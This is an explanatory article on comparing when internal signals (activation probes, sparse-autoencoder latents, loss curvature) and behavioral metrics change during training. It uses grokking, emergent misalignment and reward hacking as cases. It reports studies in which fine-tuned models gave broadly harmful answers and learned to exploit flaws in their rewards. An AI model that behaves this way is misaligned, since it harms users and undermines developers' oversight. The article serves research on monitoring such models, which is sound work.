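# Fair Experimental Comparison of Lead Time Between Internal and Behavioral Signals

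## What is compared: internal signals, behavioral metrics and lead time

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs, over thousands or millions of small steps. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A run is one training of a model from one random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its data. Anyone with the checkpoints can take two kinds of measurement at each one. A behavioral metric, such as accuracy on a test or the share of answers that a grader judges harmful, comes from the model's outputs. An internal signal comes from the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes before its output) or the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights).

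Several research groups report that some internal signal changes before behavior does. If so, a developer who watches the signal could learn that a model is about to acquire a dangerous capability, or to turn harmful, while its answers still look normal. The lead time is the gap between the two changes, usually measured in training steps. The same signal and behavior curves can give a long, zero or negative lead time, depending on how the experimenter decides when each curve has changed.

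### Internal signals and behavioral metrics

The simplest internal signal is a probe, which is a small classifier or a direction used to read a property from the activations. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built seven probes for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, paired every prompt with 30 questions, and recorded the activations at the last input token. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, scaled to length one. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction since the start of training.

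A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature, or latent, has its own direction in activation space. Researchers don't need to list traits in advance; they work out what each latent represents afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared the latents before and after fine-tuning.

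Curvature measures ignore what the model represents and describe the shape of the loss (the error that training reduces) around the current weights. The commutator defect, which Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tracks through training, works like this. Take two small batches of training data, A and B. From the same starting weights, make one training step on A and then one on B; then go back and make them in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths:

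defect = ‖θ(A then B) − θ(B then A)‖ / (‖η·g(A)‖ · ‖η·g(B)‖)

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient on a batch and η for the step size. Where the gradient is constant, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means that the loss surface is curved. Another measure in this family, the local learning coefficient, estimates how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around the current ones grows as the loss tolerance increases.

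Internal signals do not always change before behavior does. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting the delayed generalization known as grokking, notes that the overall size of the weights typically shifts at or after the transition. In Xu's experiments, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction changed before the transition on one task and after it on another. *An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 study of models that turned harmful during fine-tuning, found local changes in gradient norms and in the similarity of weight updates that did not reliably coincide with the changes in behavior.

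Behavioral metrics vary as much. The usual metric for harmfulness is the share of a model's sampled answers to a set of questions that another model grades as bad. A finer metric is the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, whether or not it ever gives that answer. This probability counts as behavioral because it is part of the output, but it can move long before a bad answer appears in a sample. One behavior can also change before another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every 5 steps of a 40-step fine-tuning on insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the learning of the coding task came before any broader misbehavior.

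### Grokking and emergent misalignment

Most lead-time claims concern one of two phenomena. The first is grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level, with very little sign of generalization before step 100,000. Grokking is attractive for lead-time research because the networks are tiny, the transition is sharp, and training accuracy can't be used to predict when it will come. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that the generalizing mechanism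 forms gradually before test accuracy jumps. But the length of the delay is partly the experimenter's choice. Power and colleagues ran the division example without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that speeds up generalization, to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, such as praising Nazi ideology or saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, and models fine-tuned on secure code showed nothing similar. To see when the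 change happens, the same team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model, and tested it every 10 steps. The probabilities of misaligned answers moved quickly at the start in both the insecure-code and secure-code runs, and the two groups separated only after about 40 steps. Someone who looked only at the insecure-code runs could have mistaken that early movement for a warning. Emergent misalignment is also more fragile than grokking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

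Grokking and fine-tuning runs have different timescales. A lead of ten steps is negligible in a grokking run, but in a fine-tuning run whose behavior changes at step 40, it is a quarter of the steps before the change.

### Lead time, and what it is made of

An onset is the training step at which a signal counts as changed under a stated rule. Lead time is the behavioral onset minus the internal onset, so it is positive when the internal signal changes first. Xu and Nghiem et al. both use this definition, but their results differ sharply. Xu trained 29 runs, 13 on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and 16 on tracking the depth of nested parentheses. Of the 27 runs that generalized, 26 had a detectable rise in the internal signal, the commutator defect. The rise came before generalization in all 26, and in the slowest runs the lead was at least 90% of the time to generalization.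 Nghiem et al. compared their trait monitor with measured misalignment in 24 runs that turned harmful. The monitor fired at an earlier checkpoint in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and at a later one in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero.

Part of the difference is surely real, since the tasks have little in common, but part comes from the rules for dating the onsets. Xu dates the internal onset to the first large rise above a starting level and the behavioral onset to near-perfect accuracy, which is the end of the transition. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to output the current misalignment rate and applied the same 6% threshold to the prediction and the measurement. A monitor that accurately tracks the current rate will have a lead of about zero, even if the activations changed earlier.

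A line of algebra separates the real part from the rest. Suppose the internal quantity really changes at step I and behavior really changes at step B. Nobody observes I or B directly. The internal measurement registers its change only after a detection delay dI, and the behavioral measurement after a delay dB. The two onsets are then I + dI and B + dB, and

observed lead = (B + dB) − (I + dI) = (B − I) + dB − dI

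or, in words: observed lead = true lead + behavioral detection delay − internal detection delay.

In any experiment, the measured lead is the true lead plus the behavioral test's detection delay, minus the internal test's. A published lead of 500 steps may therefore be entirely true lead, or it may arise only because the behavioral test takes 500 steps longer than the internal one to detect the same event. Thresholds, the number of sampled answers and the spacing of checkpoints all change one delay or the other. Trying many probes, choosing the behavioral metric after looking at the curves, and dropping runs determine which onsets are used to calculate the published lead. Design choices can affect that lead only in these two ways, unless they change the training itself.

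Most of these curves rise gradually, so the moment when a signal "really changes" is set by convention, for example as the step at which the noise-free curve has covered 1% of its eventual rise. If the two curves have different shapes, the true lead can depend on the percentage chosen. A slow internal ramp may start well before a sharp behavioral jump but reach its halfway point after the jump. A claim that the internal signal changed first is therefore incomplete without the percentage.

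### A simulated run with a true lead of zero

To see how much lead a measurement can create by itself, it helps to have a case where the right answer is known. Let a hidden quantity z rise from 0 to 1 over training as

z(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 1000)/100))

where t is the training step. The internal score is z plus random noise. The probability that an answer is harmful is 0.4z, so it levels off at 40%, which is about the highest rate that Betley and colleagues cite for fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

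| Training step | z (expected internal score) | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.018 | 0.7% |
| 700 | 0.047 | 1.9% |
| 800 | 0.119 | 4.8% |
| 900 | 0.269 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 20.0% |
| 1,100 | 0.731 | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 0.881 | 35.2% |
| 1,400 | 0.982 | 39.3% |

Both quantities follow the same curve, so they reach 1%, 10% or any other share of their rise at the same step, and the true lead is zero under every convention.

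Suppose an experimenter sets a reasonable-sounding threshold for each signal. The internal score has little noise, so the experimenter declares an onset when it passes 0.06. Harmful answers are rarer and their count fluctuates, so the experimenter declares the behavioral onset only when their rate reaches 10%. Ignoring noise, the score passes 0.06 at about step 725 and the harmful rate reaches 10% at about step 890, so the observed lead is 165 steps. Counting from step 540, where z has covered 1% of its rise, the internal delay is 185 steps and the behavioral delay is 350. The difference between these delays accounts for the entire lead.

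### Three claims behind one number

A positive lead time is used to support three different claims. The first is that the internal change happens before the behavioral one. The second is that an observer who puts equal resources into both measurements, and accepts the same number of false alarms from each, notices the internal change first. The third is that the internal signal gives more information about the coming transition than behavior measured at the same step. The identity applies only to the first claim, and the observed lead can't establish which change came first unless both delays are known.

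An internal signal can change before behavior does without being a reliable way to detect the transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, a 2026 paper, uses an internal statistic that often rises before grokking, but it shows a run in which the statistic also rises and no generalization follows. A comparable run without the transition is a control run, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control runs in which the onset rule fires. The paper uses a stricter rule that requires a sustained rise relative to a baseline, and reports that this shortens the lead somewhat. If the rule were strict enough to match the false-alarm rate of a plain accuracy test, the lead could vanish, even though the internal change still came first.

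An internal monitor can detect a change before a behavioral test does even if the internal change doesn't come first. This would happen in the simulated run if the internal score were precise enough and took little enough computation. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues needs one pass of 115 prompts through the model per checkpoint and generates no text. Their behavioral test needs 72 written answers per checkpoint, each up to 600 tokens (word fragments) long, and two calls to a grading model for every answer. On a fixed computing budget, a developer could therefore run the monitor at many more checkpoints and catch a simultaneous change sooner. But to calibrate the monitor, the team scored 624 checkpoints behaviorally, which took about 45,000 answers. Testing all 468 checkpoints of the evaluation runs would have taken about 34,000. The monitor therefore saves computation only if many later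 runs reuse it, as Nghiem and colleagues propose, and a comparison at equal computation has to include that number of runs.

Prediction is the claim with the most practical value, but also the one a signal can most easily appear to meet without adding any information. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests it on reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in its training reward. The paper takes 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained hacking, groups them by current hack rate and by the score of an internal probe, and measures the hack rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with similar current hack rates, those with higher probe scores tended to have higher rates later. In one group, the later rate rose from 0.05 to 0.18 to 0.37 across the three levels of probe score. Because it accounts for current behavior, this is a much better test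 of prediction than plotting the probe score and hack rate over training and comparing the two curves by eye.

This test does not establish which signal moves first, because the simulated run would also pass it. If 50 answers are sampled at step 700 and 50 at step 800, the expected numbers of harmful answers are about 1 and 2.4, so the two checkpoints will often show the same count and land in the same group. The internal score averages 0.047 at step 700 and 0.119 at step 800, with little noise, so it can distinguish them. It therefore predicts which checkpoint is nearer to trouble, even though its true lead is zero, because it measures the current state more precisely. Sampling more answers per checkpoint would shrink this advantage.

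A signal can predict an outcome without changing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, mentions work in which signals available before fine-tuning begins predict how aligned the resulting model will be. Such a signal has no onset, so we can't ask whether it changed before the model's behavior did.

An internal signal can give the earlier warning and detect every transition, yet still predict the timing less accurately than a behavioral metric. Suppose an internal score flips from 0 to 1 before every transition, never flips in control runs and takes almost no compute, but the flip comes anywhere from 50 to 500 steps ahead. Suppose also that the harmful-answer rate gives a later warning but rises so smoothly that a curve fitted to its early values predicts the transition to within 20 steps.

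Forecasts based only on behavior are a strong baseline for internal signals. *SimHack* (2026) uses a purely behavioral simulator to predict when reward hacking will set in, without carrying out the training run, and its median error is 11.3% of the onset time. The forecast had to account for the training recipe and the randomness of training as well as the starting rate of hacking. The data behind it cover 33 recipes and took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. Even so, the current hack rate alone is a weak baseline for judging an internal signal.

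The published evidence is mostly about the order in which internal and behavioral signals change. Barez and colleagues judge nearly all of it retrospective, because researchers analyze the mechanism after it has formed, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. They write that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it occurred.

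### Steps, doses and tokens

"Early" has two other meanings in this literature, and neither refers to a lead in training steps. Some studies fine-tune separate models on data with a growing share of bad examples, then find the share, or dose, at which each measurement first responds. Wang and colleagues did this with 6,000-example datasets, and the latent they call the "toxic persona" rose at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Each dose is measured on a different model at the end of its training. The 5% model has seen 300 bad examples and 5,700 good ones. A model trained on entirely bad data has also seen 300 bad examples one-twentieth of the way through its run, but no good ones, and there is no reason to expect the two models to be in the same state. A lead in dose is useful for screening datasets, because it suggests that the latent responds to contamination the questionnaire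 doesn't detect. It doesn't show which of the two would change first within a single run at, say, 75% bad data.

Lead time can also be measured within a single answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, estimated the probability of reward hacking at each token while fine-tuned models wrote out their reasoning. In the Llama model, the estimate was high near the beginning and then declined. In Qwen it climbed toward the end, and in Falcon the pattern depended on the share of bad training data. Lead time here is counted in tokens, and the model no longer changes, so an early signal might allow a system to halt an answer before the user sees it, but it doesn't show when in training the tendency arose. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned on reward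 hacks from those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. A high estimate at the first few tokens may therefore mean that a hack is under way, or only that the hack-trained model is writing.

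## Thresholds and baselines

Most lead-time studies, like Xu's, date the internal onset at the first reading clearly above a baseline, which falls near the start of the internal change. They date the behavioral onset at the point where the model passes a demanding test, which falls near the end of the behavioral change. If the changes are gradual, the internal signal will appear to rise first even when the two curves rise exactly together.

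In the simulated run, where the true lead is zero, the internal score and the harmful-answer rate both reach 10% of their plateaus at step 780. The harmful-answer rate reaches 50% at step 1,000 and 98% at step 1,389. An experimenter who dates the internal onset at 10% will therefore measure a lead of 0, 220 or 609 steps, depending only on whether the behavioral threshold is 10%, 50% or 98%. If the internal threshold is 98% and the behavioral threshold is 10%, the measured lead is −609 steps.

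For any two identical curves of this shape,

artificial lead = w · [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))]

where a is the share of its rise at which the internal signal counts as changed, b is the same share for behavior, and w sets how long the transition lasts (100 steps here). The artificial lead grows in proportion to w. If a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, slows the whole run tenfold, the 609 steps become 6,090. A lead that lengthens as training slows down is what a real precursor would produce, but mismatched thresholds would produce it too.

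### Xu's rules and results

Xu's study of the commutator defect, the curvature measure, lists every run, so the effect of this asymmetry is easy to trace. Every 100 to 500 steps, Xu computed the defect for five random pairs of batches and kept the median. The command-translation task, SCAN, has about 14,000 commands, and the models trained on 2,048 of them. The parentheses task, Dyck, uses strings of 24 parentheses, with 50 strings for training and 5,000 for testing.

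The internal onset is the first measurement at which the median defect exceeds both 10 times its baseline and a fixed floor of 20. The baseline is the median of the run's first three readings. The floor keeps noise from triggering the rule when the baseline is close to zero. The behavioral onset is the step at which test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row. Each entry below gives the lead, then the step of the behavioral onset.

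| Task | Learning rate | Seed 42 | Seed 137 | Seed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00001 | 112,000 of 115,000 | not run | not run |
| SCAN | 0.00005 | 13,500 of 14,500 | 25,000 of 27,000 | 12,000 of 14,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 5,800 of 6,500 | 5,300 of 7,000 | 6,200 of 7,200 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 800 of 1,800 | 14,500 of 16,000 | 2,500 of 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.001 | 900 of 1,700 | no generalization | no internal onset |
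| Dyck | 0.00003 | 65,000 of 68,000 | not run | not run |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 15,500 of 29,000 | 43,000 of 44,000 | 23,000 of 32,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0005 | 5,200 of 5,800 | 6,400 of 6,800 | 9,800 of 10,800 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 2,700 of 2,900 | 4,200 of 4,400 | 7,300 of 7,500 |
| Dyck | 0.003 | 1,600 of 2,100 | no generalization | 200 of 1,200 |
| Dyck | 0.01 | 11,000 of 11,900 | 2,600 of 2,900 | 3,500 of 3,700 |

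These leads are long partly because the internal threshold is near the bottom of its curve and the behavioral threshold is near the top of its own. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) applied the same internal rule to modular arithmetic, and the defect grew to at least 513 times its baseline in every run that generalized. The internal threshold, ten times baseline, was therefore at most 2% of the peak. With thresholds at 2% and 98%, the simulated run would show a lead of 778 steps.

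Xu's own data give a better estimate of the effect. In a separate analysis of three Dyck and three SCAN runs from the table, Xu dated generalization at the first evaluation with 95% accuracy. The internal onsets did not change, but the mean lead fell from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. So 83% of the original Dyck lead and 65% of the SCAN lead came from the time between first reaching 95% and settling above 98%. The ranking of the Dyck runs also changed. Seed 2024 had by far the longest lead under the sustained rule (7,300 steps), but only the middle one under the 95% rule (800 steps). All six leads stayed positive, which supports the signal, though 95% is still close to the end of the transition.

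Other grokking studies date generalization differently. The modular-arithmetic paper uses the first evaluation at which accuracy reaches 90%, and reports leads of 600 to 1,600 steps. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* uses the first crossing of 99%. Comparing leads across these papers would require dating all the runs again under one rule, which would need only the saved accuracy curves.

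### A lead of 0 or 11,000 steps

In the Dyck run with learning rate 0.01 and seed 42, the lead depends entirely on the requirement that test accuracy stay above 98% for three evaluations. The defect passes its threshold at step 900. Test accuracy first passes 98% at the same step, but it then falls back and fluctuates, and doesn't meet the requirement until step 11,900. The table therefore reports a lead of 11,000 steps. If behavioral onset were defined as the first crossing, the lead would be zero.

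Xu uses the sustained rule because, at this learning rate, accuracy crossed the 98% line between 80 and 87 times in each of the three runs. Xu calls this unstable grokking, in which the model reaches generalization but can't keep it, and points out that a first-crossing rule would make this run look 13 times faster than it was. That's a good argument if the question is when the model generalizes for good. But the internal rule requires only one high reading. Xu advises anyone using the defect as a monitor to wait for a sustained spike, which is stricter than the rule behind the published leads.

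The first crossing also matters more for some purposes. If the task were dangerous, a model that could do it at step 900 would already be a problem then, even if it could do it only intermittently afterwards, and the defect would have given no warning.

Xu's intervention experiments are separate evidence that the defect matters. They depend much less on thresholds, because they compare treated and untreated runs under the same behavioral rule, so most of the rule's delay cancels. On Dyck, a single push to the weights along the direction of the defect cut the time to generalization from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. When Xu removed the part of each gradient that lay outside the few directions in which an untreated run had mostly moved, generalization took about 4,500 steps. On SCAN, runs with repeated injections of noise generalized at about 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 for the fastest untreated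 run, while the single push prevented generalization. On modular arithmetic, pushes of up to 500 times a normal gradient step made no difference. Strong but partial removal of the outside component delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps, while equivalent removal based on random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps.

The removal results are more convincing. Unlike the modular-arithmetic experiments, the SCAN and Dyck experiments had no push of equal size in a random direction, so any disturbance of the weights might have sped them up. An intervention can also show that the defect is involved in generalization without showing when it starts to rise, so it can't be used to choose between the figures of 0 and 11,000.

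### What the signal is compared with

An onset rule needs a baseline, and three readings are too few to estimate one well. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the rule fires when a reading is three standard deviations above the baseline mean. If the experimenter knows the true mean and standard deviation, the rule fires on 0.13% of readings when nothing has changed. If both are estimated from three readings, it fires on 6.1%, because three readings often lie close together by chance, which makes the estimated standard deviation too small. With 20 baseline readings, the rate is about 0.4%.

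Xu's tenfold ratio is a cruder test but less sensitive to noise. It doesn't help, though, if the signal is already changing during the baseline period. In four of the Dyck runs, the internal onset is at step 200. Xu measured the defect no more often than every 100 steps, so step 200 is no later than the third reading, and the onset falls within the baseline period. Almost everything in a network changes at the start of training, so a rise there may have little to do with generalization. In the three runs at learning rate 0.001, the onset was always at step 200, while generalization came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. A rule that always signaled at step 200, without measuring anything, would have given the same lead times in these runs.

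Some internal quantities drift during training whatever the data. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question, then fine-tuned four models separately on the harmful and harmless versions. Models trained on the harmful version gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and those trained on the harmless version did so at most 0.46% of the time. Yet in two of the models, Llama and Qwen, the harmless version moved the activations 72% and 65% as far from their starting point as the harmful version did. An onset rule that fires at half the harmful run's final drift would have fired in both of these harmless runs.

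An internal onset measured against the starting model may therefore mark only the start of fine-tuning. The problem is worse when training changes all of a model's weights than when it changes only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), as in Nghiem and colleagues' main experiments. With full fine-tuning, the size of the drift had already leveled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. Any threshold below that level puts the onset at step 10, which gives the longest lead the checkpoints allow.

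A better baseline is a model trained for the same number of steps on matched harmless data. The internal onset is then the step at which the two runs separate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* uses this kind of baseline for behavior, identifying the last checkpoint at which models trained on insecure code are not significantly less aligned than their counterparts trained on secure code. A study that compares behavior with a benign run but the internal signal with the starting model favors the internal signal, because the effects of ordinary fine-tuning count only toward the internal onset. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this problem differently, with a monitor that uses both the direction and the size of the drift across all seven traits. On the extreme-sports runs, it wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

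Early warning research in other fields faces the same difficulty. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs of an abrupt transition but never go through one.

### Xu's rule in control runs

Xu's modular-arithmetic experiments provide a check on whether the tenfold rule reacts to ordinary training, because two of the six operations never led to generalization. In those control runs the defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, with a maximum of 47, which easily passes the tenfold test. Whether a run also passes the floor of 20 depends on its baseline, which must be above 0.43 for 47-fold growth and above 0.67 for 30-fold growth. Xu evidently regards the controls as having had an onset, since the paper cites their growth as the reason for calling onset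 "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking. When trained without weight decay, the other four operations showed comparable growth in the defect and almost never generalized.

If the rule fires in most control runs, its false-alarm rate is close to 100%, and an alarm is little help in predicting generalization. The defect's final size is at least 513 times baseline for the operations that generalize and at most 47 times for those that don't, but Xu notes that the curves overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. A threshold of 50 times baseline would have prevented alarms in the controls for the two operations that never generalize. Anyone with the saved defect curves could calculate how much of the mean lead of 1,117 steps would remain at that threshold, which would be a more useful number.

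The later paper on SCAN and Dyck reports no false positives among six controls trained without weight decay. However, it counts controls that went on to generalize, and none did, so the result doesn't show in how many of them the defect passed its threshold.

### Giving both signals the same false-alarm rate

One way to treat the two signals equally is to date each at the same percentage of its own peak. Neurophysiologists use this rule to time how a response spreads through the brain. *Population Response Propagation to Extrastriate Areas Evoked by Intracortical Electrical Stimulation* measures the delay at each site at 15% of that site's maximum, which is low enough to catch early activity but above the noise at most sites. In the simulated run, this rule gives the correct lead of zero. But it needs the complete curve, so it can establish the order of two changes only in retrospect, and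 a single outlier can shift the measured onset. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first set the behavioral onset at 50% of each run's maximum, but switched to an absolute threshold after an outlier late in training shifted the onset in one series of models.

To find out which signal an observer would notice first, the thresholds should be set so that both signals produce equally many false alarms. This is standard practice in sequential change detection, the branch of statistics concerned with detecting changes in a stream of measurements as it arrives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, so a short delay can't be interpreted without knowing how many false alarms came with it. In an ecological study, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict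 population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half were false. At two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. ("Run" here means a stretch of readings, not a training run.) According to the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden framed the problem as finding the procedure with the smallest worst-case delay among those whose average run length is at least some chosen value.

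CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic procedure of this kind. Express each reading x as a number of standard deviations above the baseline mean, subtract an allowance k, and add the result to a running total C that never drops below zero:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + x − k)

The alarm goes off when the running total C exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 raise C from 0 to 0.8, 1.2 and then 2.3, although no single reading is remarkable. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, because this gives the shortest delay among charts that have the same average run length when nothing has changed.

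The choice of detection rule can change the measured lead time, as figures from JMP, a maker of statistical software, show. A Shewhart chart, which judges each reading separately, gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average and takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm every 465 readings and detects the same shift in about 10. An experimenter who applied the CUSUM to an internal signal and the Shewhart rule to behavior could therefore measure a lead of about 34 checkpoints even if the two signals were identical. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2 readings against 2.6, so the better rule depends on the size of the shift.

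Lead-time studies have training runs of limited length, so the share of control runs with a false alarm is a more natural measure than the average run length. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling this kind of probability often lengthens the detection delay. For a given average run length, the share of runs with a false alarm grows with the number of readings. A rule with an average run length of 370 gives a false alarm in 2.7% of runs with 10 checkpoints and in 24% of runs with 100. If a study measures one signal more often than the other, equal thresholds per reading will not give equal false-alarm rates per run.

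To correct this, the experimenter collects control runs and sets each signal's threshold so that both signals fire in the same share of them, say 5%. The experimenter then keeps both thresholds fixed, applies them to new runs in which the transition occurs, and compares the onsets. Suppose that in the simulated run's controls the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 for the internal score and 1.2 percentage points for the harmful-answer rate, which is 3% of the plateau in each case. Thresholds at three standard deviations give both signals a false-alarm rate of 2.7% over 20 checkpoints. Ignoring noise, both signals then have their onset at step 769, so the lead is correctly zero. If the behavioral test is twice as noisy, its threshold has to rise to 7.2%, which the rate reaches at step 848, and the internal score appears to lead by about 80 steps. Matching false-alarm rates removes the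 arbitrary choice of threshold but does not correct for a difference in precision, which for a behavioral test depends mostly on how many answers the experimenter samples.

Howe's experiments come closest to this design. They test induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. Induction relies on an earlier attention head that looks at the previous token, and the internal signal is the strength of that head. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, with 15 controls that could not acquire the ability: 10 were trained on text without repetition and 5 had too few layers. The internal signal preceded the ability by a median of 975 steps and never fired in a control. The best rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would acquire the ability, but its median lead was 50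 steps. A lower threshold on the ability itself would not have helped, because the timing of its slow early rise did not correlate with the timing of the jump.

A false-alarm rate is only as reliable as the controls used to measure it. Howe also built an artificial language in which attention to the previous token is useful in itself, and there the same internal rule fired in 10 out of 10 controls. Requiring the internal signal and an early behavioral sign at the same checkpoint reduced the false alarms to 0 out of 10 and left a median lead of 1,900 steps. In Howe's earlier work on grokking, one probe had shown a lead of 34,200 steps, but it then fired in new control runs and turned out to be responding largely to the interventions Howe had used to speed up or delay grokking.

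The number of controls also matters. If a rule doesn't fire in any of 10 control runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. With Howe's minimum of five controls, it could be as high as 45%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 controls with no alarms. Running that many is practical for tiny transformers but very expensive for anything larger.

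### When the internal threshold is too strict

Strict thresholds can also hide a real lead. If the internal curve of the simulated run is moved 200 steps earlier, to a midpoint at step 800, and the behavioral curve is left in place, the true lead becomes 200 steps at every percentage. Behavior reaches 10% of its plateau at step 780, when the internal score has covered 45% of its rise, so with a 10% behavioral threshold, any internal threshold above 45% makes the measured lead negative. With a 90% internal threshold, the internal onset comes at step 1,020, and the internal signal appears to lag by 240 steps. The equal noise levels and three-standard-deviation thresholds used above put the onsets at steps 569 and 769, which recovers the 200-step lead.

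When the training setup changes, a fixed threshold can end up at a fraction of the signal's peak that nobody would choose on purpose, such as 90%. This may have happened with Xu's floor of 20. On modular arithmetic, the defect peaked at about 10,000 at the slowest learning rate and at only about 20 to 60 at the fastest, so the floor is about 0.2% of the peak in the slow runs and at least a third of it in the fast ones. Xu reports that the lead shrinks from 95% of the time to generalization at the slowest rate to 24% at a learning rate of 0.003, and attributes this to the overlap of memorization and generalization in fast runs. That may be right, but a floor that is higher relative to the peak in fast runs would also shorten their leads, and would make the fitted growth of lead with training time steeper than it is.

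The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on LoRA runs had the same problem when they applied it unchanged to full fine-tuning. Given one dangerous and one safe checkpoint, it still scored the dangerous one higher at least 92% of the time. But at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints, while its false-positive rate was at most 2.6%. On a larger Qwen model, one version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team refitted it on that model's runs, after which it missed 16.4%. A lead-time study that reused the old thresholds would have found late alarms or none, even though the activations still contained most of the information.

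## Sample budgets and statistical power

A behavioral test can miss a rare behavior because it samples too few answers. Nghiem and colleagues tested each checkpoint with 72 written answers. If a model answers harmfully 1% of the time, almost half of such tests will contain no harmful answers, and no threshold can detect a behavior that isn't in the sample. Internal scores usually need far fewer samples, so a small budget delays the behavioral onset more than the internal one and lengthens the measured lead.

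### Why a mean activation needs fewer samples

A probe gives a real number on every prompt. Suppose these readings vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation σ, and training shifts their mean by δ. The mean of n readings has a standard error of σ/√n, so the shift reaches three standard errors when

n = 9 · (σ/δ)²

Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 9 prompts, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 36. An answer graded yes or no carries much less information when "yes" is rare. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 0 to 0.5%, 199 answers out of 200 still look like those of a safe model.

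Activations also avoid one of the two sources of noise in a behavioral score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

variance of the mean score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question) / n

An activation read at the end of a fixed prompt is the same every time, so the second term is zero. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also reduces the first term, because a prompt with a high reading at one checkpoint tends to have a high reading at the next. If the readings at two checkpoints correlate at 0.9, the variance of the measured change is a tenth of what fresh prompts would give.

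A single prompt is enough in favorable cases. Wang and colleagues could accurately classify their fine-tuned GPT-4o models as aligned or misaligned from the average activation of their best latents on any one evaluation prompt. But those models had finished training, and a monitor has to detect the change while it is still small. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the formula gives 3,600 prompts, and with that many, counting harmful answers may be quicker.

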